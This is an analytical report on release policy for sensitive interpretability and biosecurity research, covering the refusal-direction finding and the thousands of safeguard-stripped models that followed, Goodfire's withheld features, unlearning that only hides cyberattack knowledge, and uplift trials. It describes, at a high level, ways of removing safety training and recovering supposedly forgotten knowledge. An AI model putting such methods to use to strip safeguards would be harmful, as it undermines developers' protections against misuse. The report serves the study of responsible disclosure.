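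The export definition is the closest to the already-public criterion, but its drawback as a guide to release is that posting a tool online makes the tool published. A group can use the definition to establish that it may post a tool without a licence, but not to decide whether posting it is wise. A useful criterion has to be based on what was public *before* the release.

### Hard cases

Neuronpedia is an index that gathers tools from OpenAI, Goodfire, EleutherAI, Fudan University and many others on one site. Under the export definition, an index of published items adds nothing. Under the compilation rule, the answer depends on whether a new pattern emerges. Practical obscurity gives the most sensible answer, because a person who can type one query instead of reading thirty papers has gained something. The gain is small if each tool already has its own popular download page, but it may be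 large if the index collects remarks from thirty papers on how to avoid a particular monitor.

**A known result repeated on another model.** He et al. used the same procedure to find a refusal feature in two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best feature was in a different layer in each model, and its effect differed too. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, strengthening the feature raised the larger model's refusals from about 69% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% on safe ones. The smaller model's refusals rose from 60% to 76% on unsafe prompts and from 4% to 10% on safe ones. Someone who knew the result for one model would therefore know what method to use on the other, but not what result it would give.

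A trained tool can carry over more directly. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for Google's chat models by adjusting those for the corresponding base models, which have not had the later training for conversation. This was faster than training from scratch. Publishing a tool for one variant therefore makes it faster to train a tool for the other, but doesn't make that second tool public. Outsiders can't repeat the work on a closed model at all, so a finding about an open-weight model does little to justify publishing the corresponding finding about a closed one.

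**A leaked item.** Under the executive order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify identical or similar information. One good reason for such a rule is that readers can't be sure a leak is genuine. Erwin Knoll, editor of *The Progressive*, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that the injunction barred him even from confirming or denying what others had printed, in case this gave a clue to the article's contents. Similarly, if someone leaks a list of the features a company's monitor watches, a researcher who publishes an analysis of the list may confirm to attackers that it is accurate and current.

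Outsiders may also struggle to tell a leak from an independent derivation. The government suspected that scientists had leaked H-bomb information to other writers. One person quoted in the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* replied that the writers could have made the same mistakes as Morland because they used the same public materials. The word "automatically" in the order is sensible, because it leaves officials free to declassify something after a leak. Once every attacker has a leaked file and knows it is real, restricting discussion mainly hampers defenders. Until then, a group that treats the leak as publication lets the leaker decide what is public for everyone.

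When a party releases an item carelessly, its carelessness matters much less than whether it can still undo the release. Under the executive order, an agency may reclassify officially released information only under several conditions, one of which is that it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Similarly, if a laboratory accidentally posts a sensitive probe and three people download it, the laboratory may be able to remove the file and ask for the copies back. Another group that republishes the probe that week destroys this chance, even though the probe was already public. After thousands of downloads, the laboratory can't recover the probe whether or not another group republishes it.

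**A paper that few people have read** is plainly published under the export rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) exempted material in a library open to the public, even if it was expensive to buy. The Supreme Court took a different view of old notices in an earlier privacy case, which it discussed in *Reporters Committee*. The US Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 squadron noticeboards, and law students later asked for copies. The Court accepted that a new release could still do harm, because many of those who had access at the time might never have identified a particular cadet or might have forgotten him. It allowed the release of edited summaries if removing the identifying details was enough to protect the cadets.

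Researchers could discuss an obscure paper's general finding and leave out the detail that makes it usable. They can also check how obscure the paper is. Knoll told MPR that during the *Progressive* case, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan to see whether he could find the material. A research group could ask a colleague outside the project to look for the earlier result, without giving her the paper's title, and note how long she takes.

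### Questions that a definition must answer

A usable definition has to name the item that is already public and say how it compares with the new one. The Qwen3 autoencoders make a good example. Suppose that He and colleagues had justified their release in June 2026 by pointing to Qwen-Scope, which Deng and colleagues had published a month earlier. (They did not make this argument.)

| Question | Answer in this example |
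|---|---|
| Is it the same item or an equivalent? | A rough equivalent. Qwen-Scope covers one kind of activation in each layer. He and colleagues cover three for their two smaller models, and they used different training data. |
| For which model? | Mostly different ones. Deng and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen3. He and colleagues used the chat versions, including one with 4 billion parameters, a size that Qwen-Scope leaves out. |
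| For whom is it public? | People who can load a model's weights and run code. Others would need a hosted version. |
| At what cost could they get the new item without the release? | Fourteen chips and public data for the whole set, and less for a single layer. |
| Since when? | One month, so few people may have begun using Qwen-Scope. |

An item's date can count against it whether the item is old or new. Code from years ago may no longer run, and a finding about a closed model may describe a version that the company has since replaced. A promised release doesn't count as already public. He and colleagues wrote in their paper that the code and weights would follow "in the coming months". They identified the features they had used for steering, but until those files appeared, a reader would have had to train a new autoencoder and find the corresponding features.

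Given these answers, Qwen-Scope would be a weak justification for the new release. There are better justifications, such as the limited abilities of models this small.

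## How interpretability groups have decided what to release

No AI company is known to have a written policy that lets its researchers release sensitive interpretability work because an equivalent is already public. Some groups make this argument in a few sentences accompanying a particular release, while others give a different reason or none. The fullest example is a 2024 study of how chat models refuse requests. Enough time has passed to compare its argument with what people did afterwards.

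### The refusal finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends on a simple internal feature. This held across several families of open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. The finding gave people a new way to remove a model's safeguards. The team published the method and a demonstration that readers could run, and did not mention holding anything back.

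The team based its view of whether publishing had been good on balance on what was already public. Earlier work had shown that people could cheaply undo safety training by training a model further on malicious examples. For every chat model in the study, developers had also published the base version, which had never had safety training. The team concluded, "We don't view disclosure of our methodology as introducing new risk."

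They acknowledged that their method was simpler and cheaper than the earlier ones. Two months later they also accepted that it made removing safeguards slightly easier, at a cost of less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters, but maintained that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open-weight models. A lower cost tends to bring in new users, so they should have given this concession more weight. The base models were also a poor equivalent, because they continue a text instead of following instructions, and an unskilled person would get much less out of them.

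Andy Zou, the lead author of a 2023 paper on related methods, then disputed the credit for the work, objecting that a demonstration in his paper's code repository already did much the same thing. The refusal team replied that they had read the relevant part of the paper carefully but had not known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model. They added a section on earlier work. If specialists working on the same problem missed the demonstration, few would-be misusers are likely to have found it.

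Specialists also underestimated how many people would want the new method. In the discussion that followed, one researcher doubted that anyone trying to remove refusals would choose it over further training. But one of the authors later counted more than 2,000 altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and said he didn't know why people preferred the technique. Neel Nanda, who supervised Arditi and colleagues, later put the number at about 5,000, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads each. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone. OpenAI released that open-weight model in 2025 after concluding that it added little danger.

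Nanda originally thought publication was clearly fine because anyone who cared enough to remove a model's safeguards would retrain it. He later wrote, "I was wrong on that one," explaining that there had turned out to be real demand for the technique. He guesses that it spread because it was easier than retraining and needed less computing power, which mattered most to hobbyists who had little, and because other people wrote good software libraries and tutorials for it.

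Those libraries and tutorials show why it is hard to judge a release by its contents. The team published a method and a demonstration, and other people turned them into convenient tools. A group that asks whether its own code is easier to use than what already exists will therefore underestimate the effect of a simple idea, because simple ideas are the easiest for others to package.

### New risk or a new way of doing the same thing

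The altered models show that Nanda was wrong about who would bother to remove safeguards, but not that anyone did more harm as a result. People who used the new technique might otherwise have used retrained models, in which case it only replaced an older method.

Nanda still believes that models without safeguards would have been available either way. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and upload the result for others to download. People who download it don't need to know how it was made, so the difficulty of the method matters only to the few who make such models. If a good retrained version of a model was already on Hugging Face, another fifty altered versions would hardly help a criminal.

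A technique that needs little computing power can remove restrictions from models that nobody would have bothered to retrain, and can do so sooner. Retraining a very large model takes much more computing power than retraining a small one, and large models are generally more useful for serious misuse. If the technique made an unrestricted version of the best open-weight model available within days instead of months, it added risk even though retraining could eventually have produced something similar.

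The total number of altered models can't settle this, but the records of a site like Hugging Face could go some way. Suppose people were uploading 100 retrained models without safeguards each month before the finding. If a year later they upload 20 of these and 80 made with the new technique, most of them have simply switched. If they upload 100 retrained models and 400 made with the new technique, the technique has probably added something, unless uploads of all kinds have also grown fivefold. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

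Upload dates would also show how long the first unrestricted version of each major model took to appear, before and after April 2024. The delay for the largest models would be especially informative. Somebody would then have to test whether the early versions worked well, because a retrained model that has lost half its ability is a poor substitute.

Finding out what people do with these models would be much harder. Many may only want a chatbot that doesn't refuse harmless questions, or that will write violent fiction. They can run the models on their own machines, where nobody else sees their requests. User surveys would help a little, as would police records of crimes in which someone used an altered model, if investigators noted how it had been altered.

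For now, the claim that the technique added "no new risk" looks too strong, but "little new risk" may well be right. The technique did make it easier to remove safeguards, and thousands of uploads show that this mattered to some people. But none of the published counts shows a serious harm that a retrained model would not also have made possible.

The team's assessment also had to cover models that did not exist yet. Gpt-oss came out more than a year after the finding, and people soon began altering it. Retraining works on later models too, so the comparison between the two methods may still hold. But more capable models let each additional misuser do more harm, so a small increase in the number of misusers matters more than it did in 2024.

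The team hoped that publishing would show how fragile safeguards on open-weight models are and inform decisions about releasing more powerful ones. Nanda thinks it probably raised awareness, but he doesn't know whether it changed any decision. He thinks it had a much larger effect on research. The paper has more than 400 citations, drew newcomers into interpretability and inspired some work at every leading laboratory. Researchers at Meta have published a way to guard against the technique. These benefits are substantial and could justify the release even if it added some risk. That argument would require weighing the benefits against the harm, whereas the team declared the harm to be zero.

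### Goodfire's removed features

Goodfire, the interpretability company discussed earlier for removing crime-related features, held some material back and gave a different reason for releasing the rest. In December 2024, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues announced, in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a sparse autoencoder for what they believed was the most capable open model with interpretability tools. At first, people could use it only through Goodfire's service, Ember. Eighteen days later, Goodfire offered this autoencoder and a smaller one as downloads in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

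The company removed about 30% of the features from the smaller model's autoencoder and about 3.5% from the larger model's. Outsiders can infer little from these figures about how much sensitive material it withheld, because both include dead features, and the smaller model's autoencoder may have had more of them. Separate counts of dead and sensitive features would have been much more informative.

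The result was an informal set of tiers:

| Item | Who could get it |
|---|---|
| Autoencoders without the removed features | Anyone, as a download |
| Feature labels | Users of Ember |
| Removed features | Safety researchers whose requests Goodfire approved |

According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, the company also filtered user inputs and model outputs in its service. It considered requests for the removed features case by case. The January announcement did not mention the removal, but Goodfire disclosed it on the download page for the larger autoencoder, where it called the removed features "toxic" and gave an address for requests.

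McGrath and colleagues argued that releasing autoencoders for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. They did not argue that equivalent autoencoders were already public. In the earlier formula, their argument concerns *s*, the harm that each misuser would do. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on what would-be misusers already know or can do, because if a model can't give useful help with a weapon, it doesn't matter how many people learn to steer it.

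The argument is only as good as the evidence about the model, and Goodfire offered an impression instead of test results. The argument also has to be made again for every new model. Goodfire accepted this and promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew and to build them into a plan for matching its precautions to the risks.

One of the company's own demonstrations gives the argument some support. The researchers asked Llama about the Andromeda galaxy while using a feature to make it talk like a pirate. At a moderate setting, the style changed and most of the facts stayed correct. At a higher setting, many facts were wrong. When the researchers raised it further, every factual claim was wrong, though the AI model grading the answers still scored them highly. This would be a serious drawback for someone who wanted accurate technical instructions. But the test covered only one harmless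 behaviour and one topic, and a more careful user could choose a lower setting.

The crime-related features that Goodfire removed had little to do with the risks it discussed. They would embarrass a company offering a public service but wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and outsiders could probably have recreated them. The removal therefore makes more sense as content moderation than as a barrier to dangerous misuse.

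There is little sign that anyone has used the autoencoders heavily. The download page for the larger one at one point showed five downloads in the previous month, though such counters can miss some kinds of use. The most popular altered models had more than 100,000 downloads. This contrast fits the idea that people with no interest in research want a finished model rather than a tool for studying one.

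Goodfire has more recently moved towards releasing material that it can't remove. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with an atlas of the individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. They found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, although researchers had long considered them too muddled to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, another AI model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

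A company that trains an autoencoder can delete features before sharing it. But neurons are part of the model, so everyone who has downloaded Qwen already has them. Goodfire can withhold only its descriptions of the neurons. AI research agents produced those descriptions, so other groups with similar agents could write their own. It is unclear whether the moderation policy that Goodfire wrote for Ember applies to the atlas.

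### Anthropic's tools for open models

Anthropic's choice of what to release from its work on natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, looks like a safety policy but may not be one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed and tested the method mainly on three Claude models. In May 2026 they published the method and their findings about Claude, but they released trained autoencoders only for popular open-weight models. They also released the training code and, with Neuronpedia, a website where anyone could try the tools.

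Anthropic said it was releasing these to support further development and give other researchers hands-on experience. Its announcement discusses two limitations, that the explanations can be wrong and that the method is expensive. It does not discuss misuse or give a safety reason for releasing trained tools only for open models.

Outsiders should not infer a release rule from Anthropic's choice not to publish a verbalizer for Claude. The verbalizer, the part that writes the explanations, is a modified copy of the model under study, so publishing one for Claude would mean publishing a version of Claude's weights. Outsiders also can't record Claude's activations, so they would have nothing to feed into it. Anthropic did not give these facts as its reasons, but they are enough to explain the choice without a rule.

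In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. They released their code, the trained tools and an online demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model as part of a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They gave no safety reason in their short note for what they chose to share.

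Anthropic had some grounds for using the already-public argument for natural language autoencoders. While Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were preparing their paper, they learned that another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a closely related method. Other groups had already trained models to answer questions about activations. The Anthropic team adapted its own tools to that task, and the adapted tools did better than a model with no preparation, but a simpler kind of preparation that used fewer resources was often about as good.

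In the audit exercise described earlier, however, the investigators did not know what to ask, and the new tool clearly outperformed earlier ones. Whether an equivalent already existed therefore depended on what someone wanted to do. Someone with a specific question about a model's activations could have used public methods, while someone looking for hidden material without any clues would have gained more from the new release. A misuser trying to find out what a developer had trained an open model to conceal could be in either position, so a general statement that "similar tools exist" is unhelpful.

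The choice of layer limits what people can do with a ready-made tool. In the same audit, the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases but not the motivation that connected them. Someone who had only a tool for the wrong layer would miss that motivation, the most important fact. Anthropic also released the training code, so anyone with enough computing power, whether an honest auditor or not, could train a tool for a different layer.

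### Knowledge that models only appear to forget

In November 2026, another project in the Anthropic Fellows Program produced a finding that is sensitive in a different way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", training intended to make a model forget dangerous material, in this case knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

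The usual test for unlearning is a multiple-choice exam. A model that has forgotten the subject should score about 25% on four-option questions, the same as guessing. But a model can choose the wrong letter and still contain the right answer, so the researchers also compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

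The general conclusion was already known. 凤凰网 points to October 2024 work by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on facts they had supposedly forgotten, which gave readers good reason to distrust unlearning. The newer study adds results for many specific models and explains how the knowledge is hidden inside them.

The already-public argument is unusually strong for the models in this study. They were public before the researchers examined them, and they were altered versions of other open-weight models. Someone who wants the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove can normally download the original model, which never went through unlearning, so finding out that the altered copy still contains that knowledge gives them nothing useful.

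Research on detecting knowledge that remains after unlearning would be harmless for models whose original version, or an equivalent, is already public, but potentially dangerous if a company released only the version that had gone through unlearning. Suppose a developer trains a very capable model with no public equivalent, applies unlearning to its knowledge of cyberattacks, and publishes the result while keeping the original private. A detailed account of how to tell that the knowledge remains, and where, could then help people recover something they couldn't get elsewhere.

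Developers have the most to gain from the general finding, because they can act on it before releasing a model. Özcan and colleagues list unlearning among the promising safeguards for open-weight models. They acknowledge that critics doubt its resistance to tampering, but think it is much too early to dismiss the method. A company that relied on an exam score of 25% might release a model believing it was safe, and could not recall it afterwards. The company needs to know that the score is misleading, which doesn't require giving every outsider a working procedure for restoring the knowledge in its particular model.

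This suggests publishing the conclusion and the improved test widely, but being more cautious with procedures for recovering a specific model's removed knowledge if no version with that knowledge intact is public. The already-public criterion leads to the same result only if the group applies it to the dangerous ability rather than the published weights, because the ability is public only if an intact version is.

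Shone and Dunlap also found that ordinary neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Since neurons come with the model, withholding a trained steering tool for an open-weight model now gives less protection than it seemed to when Goodfire was deleting features in 2024. A person still has to find the right neurons, but AI agents can help with that.

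### What conference checklists miss

Academic authors often have to answer a question about release on a conference checklist. The answer in the two papers quoted earlier is "N/A", but two papers can't show how common that answer is. The question covers only data and models, so it can miss much of what was at issue in the other releases discussed here.

The trained autoencoders from Goodfire and Anthropic are models, so their makers would at least have to decide whether the risk of misuse was high. The refusal finding consisted of a result, a method and a short demonstration. A team could honestly answer "N/A" for these because they include neither data nor a model. Yet the finding led to thousands of altered models. The question also would not apply to the unlearning study if its authors published only their analysis.

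Even an author who thinks carefully about the question may have trouble answering it. *ScopeSAE*, one of those two papers, based its justification on where its components came from and did not address whether the new code makes them easier to use. The refusal team also worked with existing models and well-known ideas, and their work became popular because it combined them conveniently.

A better question would be what a release makes easier for readers, and for which readers. It would cover findings, methods and code as well as models. For most interpretability papers the answer would still be short, since a study of how a small model adds two numbers doesn't help anyone cause harm. For the refusal finding, the team would have had to write that people with little money or experience could now remove safeguards that had previously taken some effort to remove, though it might still have decided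 to publish.

Arditi and colleagues explained their decision more fully than a checklist would have required, in a blog post published before any conference could have asked for their reasons. Because they stated that cheap retraining made their method harmless, Nanda could later compare this claim with the number of people who used the method and identify which part had been wrong.

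## Marginal uplift in biosecurity

Nanda could count altered models, but nobody had measured how much more people could do with the new technique. Biosecurity researchers have tried to measure something similar for AI models that answer questions about biology. These models learned much of their biology from published papers and textbooks, so the already-public criterion would allow most of their answers. The researchers instead ask what a particular person can do with the model that she couldn't do with a search engine.

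In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) count as *uplift* only the increase a model provides over what someone could achieve with other public resources, such as internet search, the open literature and community forums. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. Researchers therefore have to specify whose ability they are measuring, at what task and against what baseline.

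### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to a control group and 77 to a group with AI. Random assignment makes a large difference in talent between the groups unlikely, so a large difference in results would suggest that the AI caused it.

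The control group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other group had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. An uplift study differs from a test of what a model knows because it has a control group. A fact that is easy to find online won't affect the result, because both groups will find it.

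Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. The preregistered main measure was the share of each group that completed the three central tasks. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

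### What the trials found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but even that gap could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

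Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it saw, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably. Outside forecasters had also expected higher completion rates than the trial found. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. One reason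 for such expectations was that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's performance on such questions turned out to be a poor guide to how much it helps a beginner in the lab.

AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working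 with and without AI.

One exception in that study was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave both groups the published paper describing the underlying method. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI 53%, which was too close to show a difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI had much less to contribute because participants no longer had to find the method themselves. The result is uncertain, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if their explanation is right, novices gained a lot from being handed the paper, even though it was already public.

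Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon, ran the largest of these studies. They asked 527 people with a little scientific training to write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group worked with a search engine and another with an unreleased AI model. A third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

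Testing showed no material uplift from the model in biology, although experts rated its biological instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of cases. Good instruction therefore did not reliably produce better plans. Only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift, and after Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert opinions about what would have worked.

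These results shouldn't be averaged because the studies measured different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and separate results for different kinds of people. A lone amateur mainly gains information, and still lacks skill and equipment. An organised group can pool its members' skills to put the same information into practice. A state programme gains less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but even a small improvement could matter more there.

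Measured uplift also depends on the control group. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection compared ten novices using its open-weight model Beam with ten using a rival open-weight model, and had no group with internet access alone. Most people in both groups scored zero. This comparison can suggest whether Beam is more dangerous than the rival, but not whether either model is more helpful than a search engine.

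### Testing the claim that it is on the internet anyway

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, tested this claim in a pilot study. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported the results in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The organisation sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. To see what the models added, it used software to run equivalent web searches for each request and compile what a competent person could have found in a similar time. It then graded the difference between this material and the model's answer.

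Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave answers that the organisation judged technically accurate and usable.

Each request was a single message with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model, so Hadley calls the figures lower bounds. This is fair for the models' willingness to help, since a persistent user can rephrase a request. In the pilot, models fulfilled 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm and 42% when it was to do research, with nothing else changed. But the comparison with web search may not be a lower bound, because the automated search could have missed pages that a patient person would have found, and the model would then have got credit for public information.

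The count of 15 models may also be less alarming than it sounds. The models answered an average of about 90 requests each, and a model was counted if even one answer went beyond the baseline. Other people had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27 models. Tech Against Terrorism graded the answers itself, and no human participants tried to use them.

Even so, the pilot is a useful reply to people who say that a model can't add anything to what is already on the internet. Their claim covers every answer, so a few genuine exceptions refute it. Hadley also objects that they imagine a single decisive piece of information. He thinks an isolated person who is becoming radicalised may gain more from many small corrections and steady encouragement, which a web page doesn't offer. The pilot did not test this because it didn't include conversations.

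### The horsepox paper

Biologists were arguing about prior publication before chatbots could help with laboratory work. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had built an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to the smallpox virus. Critics feared that the same approach could help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated.

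In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) defended publication partly by arguing that the knowledge was already available. They wrote that talented scientists "do not need a blueprint to extract knowledge well described in published works", and cited earlier research on related viruses. They also argued that the work was still very difficult because it required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have, and because published methods leave out details that experts take for granted.

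The already-public criterion and the uplift argument together imply that an expert didn't need the paper and a beginner couldn't use it. Neither covers the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could follow the work but might not have managed it first. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, considered the worry that publication would lower barriers. They judged, in a sentence they later corrected in *Erratum for DiEuliis and Gronvall* (2018), that publication might help only experienced actors, since much of the information was already in the literature. Helping experienced actors is still a concern, because they are the most likely to succeed.

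Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that publishing the process did lower the technical hurdles to making smallpox, and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, noted that nobody had synthesised a virus from this group before. He also thought that the main claimed benefit, a new smallpox vaccine, had weak scientific support and an even weaker business case.

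Koblentz's point about priority reveals a gap in the defence that earlier papers had already published the steps. A scientist who has read several papers on separate steps still doesn't know whether the steps will work together. Once a team has made them work for a close relative of the virus she wants, she knows which of several possible routes to try and can be more confident that months of effort won't be wasted. Noyce and Evans themselves wrote that their result shows that probably no virus is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. If it does show this, their paper added to what was known, even if every step was already in print.

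How much the horsepox paper added is harder to say. Thiel (2018), the paper's academic editor, thought in *Synthetic viruses* that it brought no major change in the likelihood of smallpox's return. Four Canadian federal agencies had also evaluated the paper at its authors' request, and their comments guided the final version. The argument continued after publication. The journal's sister journal *PLOS Pathogens* later printed four opposing opinions, which Coyne (2018) introduced in *Horsepox*. None of the four sides could cite an uplift study. A trial comparing teams that had the horsepox paper with teams that had only the earlier literature could have settled much of the disagreement, but it would have been far too dangerous to run with the real task.

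### The H5N1 papers

The US government has a panel for such disputes, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on legitimate research that people could misuse. In June 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing this research, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response when a much more urgent case arose in late 2011.

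Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier's group had submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, US officials asked the board for advice, though the board had no legal power to stop publication.

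In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It recommended that the journals print the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board's reason, that the potential harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits".

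By then Fouchier had announced the main finding at an influenza conference, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the headlines that followed. Anyone who read a newspaper could learn that the experiment had worked, but the board still treated the instructions as worth protecting. Novelty mattered to this judgement in a limited way, in that publishing a method can do less harm the more of it people already have.

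The board reversed its advice after about three months. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva produced a letter from 22 scientists and health officials calling for full publication. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts, which had more information about how easily the altered viruses spread, and recommended publishing both. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the members now thought the research was less dangerous than they first had. One member, Ken Berns, also cited the lack of a good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, which no agency was willing to set up. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

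The reversal is therefore poor evidence that redaction is wrong in principle. The board had recommended a middle course between publication and secrecy before anyone had built a way to carry it out. Tiered sharing schemes try to provide one. Goodfire could offer the features it had removed to approved safety researchers because it alone handled the requests and had far fewer people to satisfy.

### A trial for interpretability tools

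No comparable uplift trial of an interpretability tool appears to have been published. The closest is the audit exercise described earlier, in which automated auditors found a model's hidden motivation more often with Anthropic's new tool than without it. That exercise had a control condition, a task and a measure, but the participants were AI systems doing a defender's job.

A trial with human participants would be easier to run in interpretability than in biology, because the task could be to alter an open-weight model, which takes a rented computer and a day or two instead of a laboratory and eight weeks. The task could also be harmless. For example, researchers could train a model to refuse all questions about gardening and ask participants to remove the refusal without damaging the model's other abilities. Software could check how many gardening questions the altered model answers and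 how well it does on a general test. An artificial refusal might be easier to remove than a developer's real safeguards, so the researchers would first have to check that known methods work about equally well on both.

Such a trial could also separate two of the premises that the already-public criterion leaves out, awareness and ease of use. It would need three groups:

| Group | What its members receive |
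|---|---|
| A | The internet and ordinary AI assistants |
| B | The same, and a link to the public equivalent |
| C | The same as A, and the new tool |

The difference between A and B shows how much people gain from hearing about something already public, and the difference between B and C shows how much easier the new tool is to use. Suppose that 10% of group A succeeds, 40% of group B and 45% of group C. The new tool is then hardly more convenient than the old one, and the main danger is publicity. Suppose instead that the figures are 35%, 40% and 80%. Most people who look for the public version can then already find it, and the main danger is convenience. Afterwards the researchers could also give group B the new tool, as Gupta and colleagues did with their revised plans, to see whether the two tools together achieve more than either alone. About 80 people per group would be enough to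 detect a rise from 20% to 40%.

A small research group that can't afford this could borrow the method of the Tech Against Terrorism pilot and have an AI agent spend a fixed time searching for public ways to do what the new tool does. The group would then compare the results with the planned release. This would at least give it a record of what is public that other people can check, instead of only its own impression. The group could also have AI agents attempt the alteration many times, with and without the tool. These agents might do better than real beginners, though, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them.

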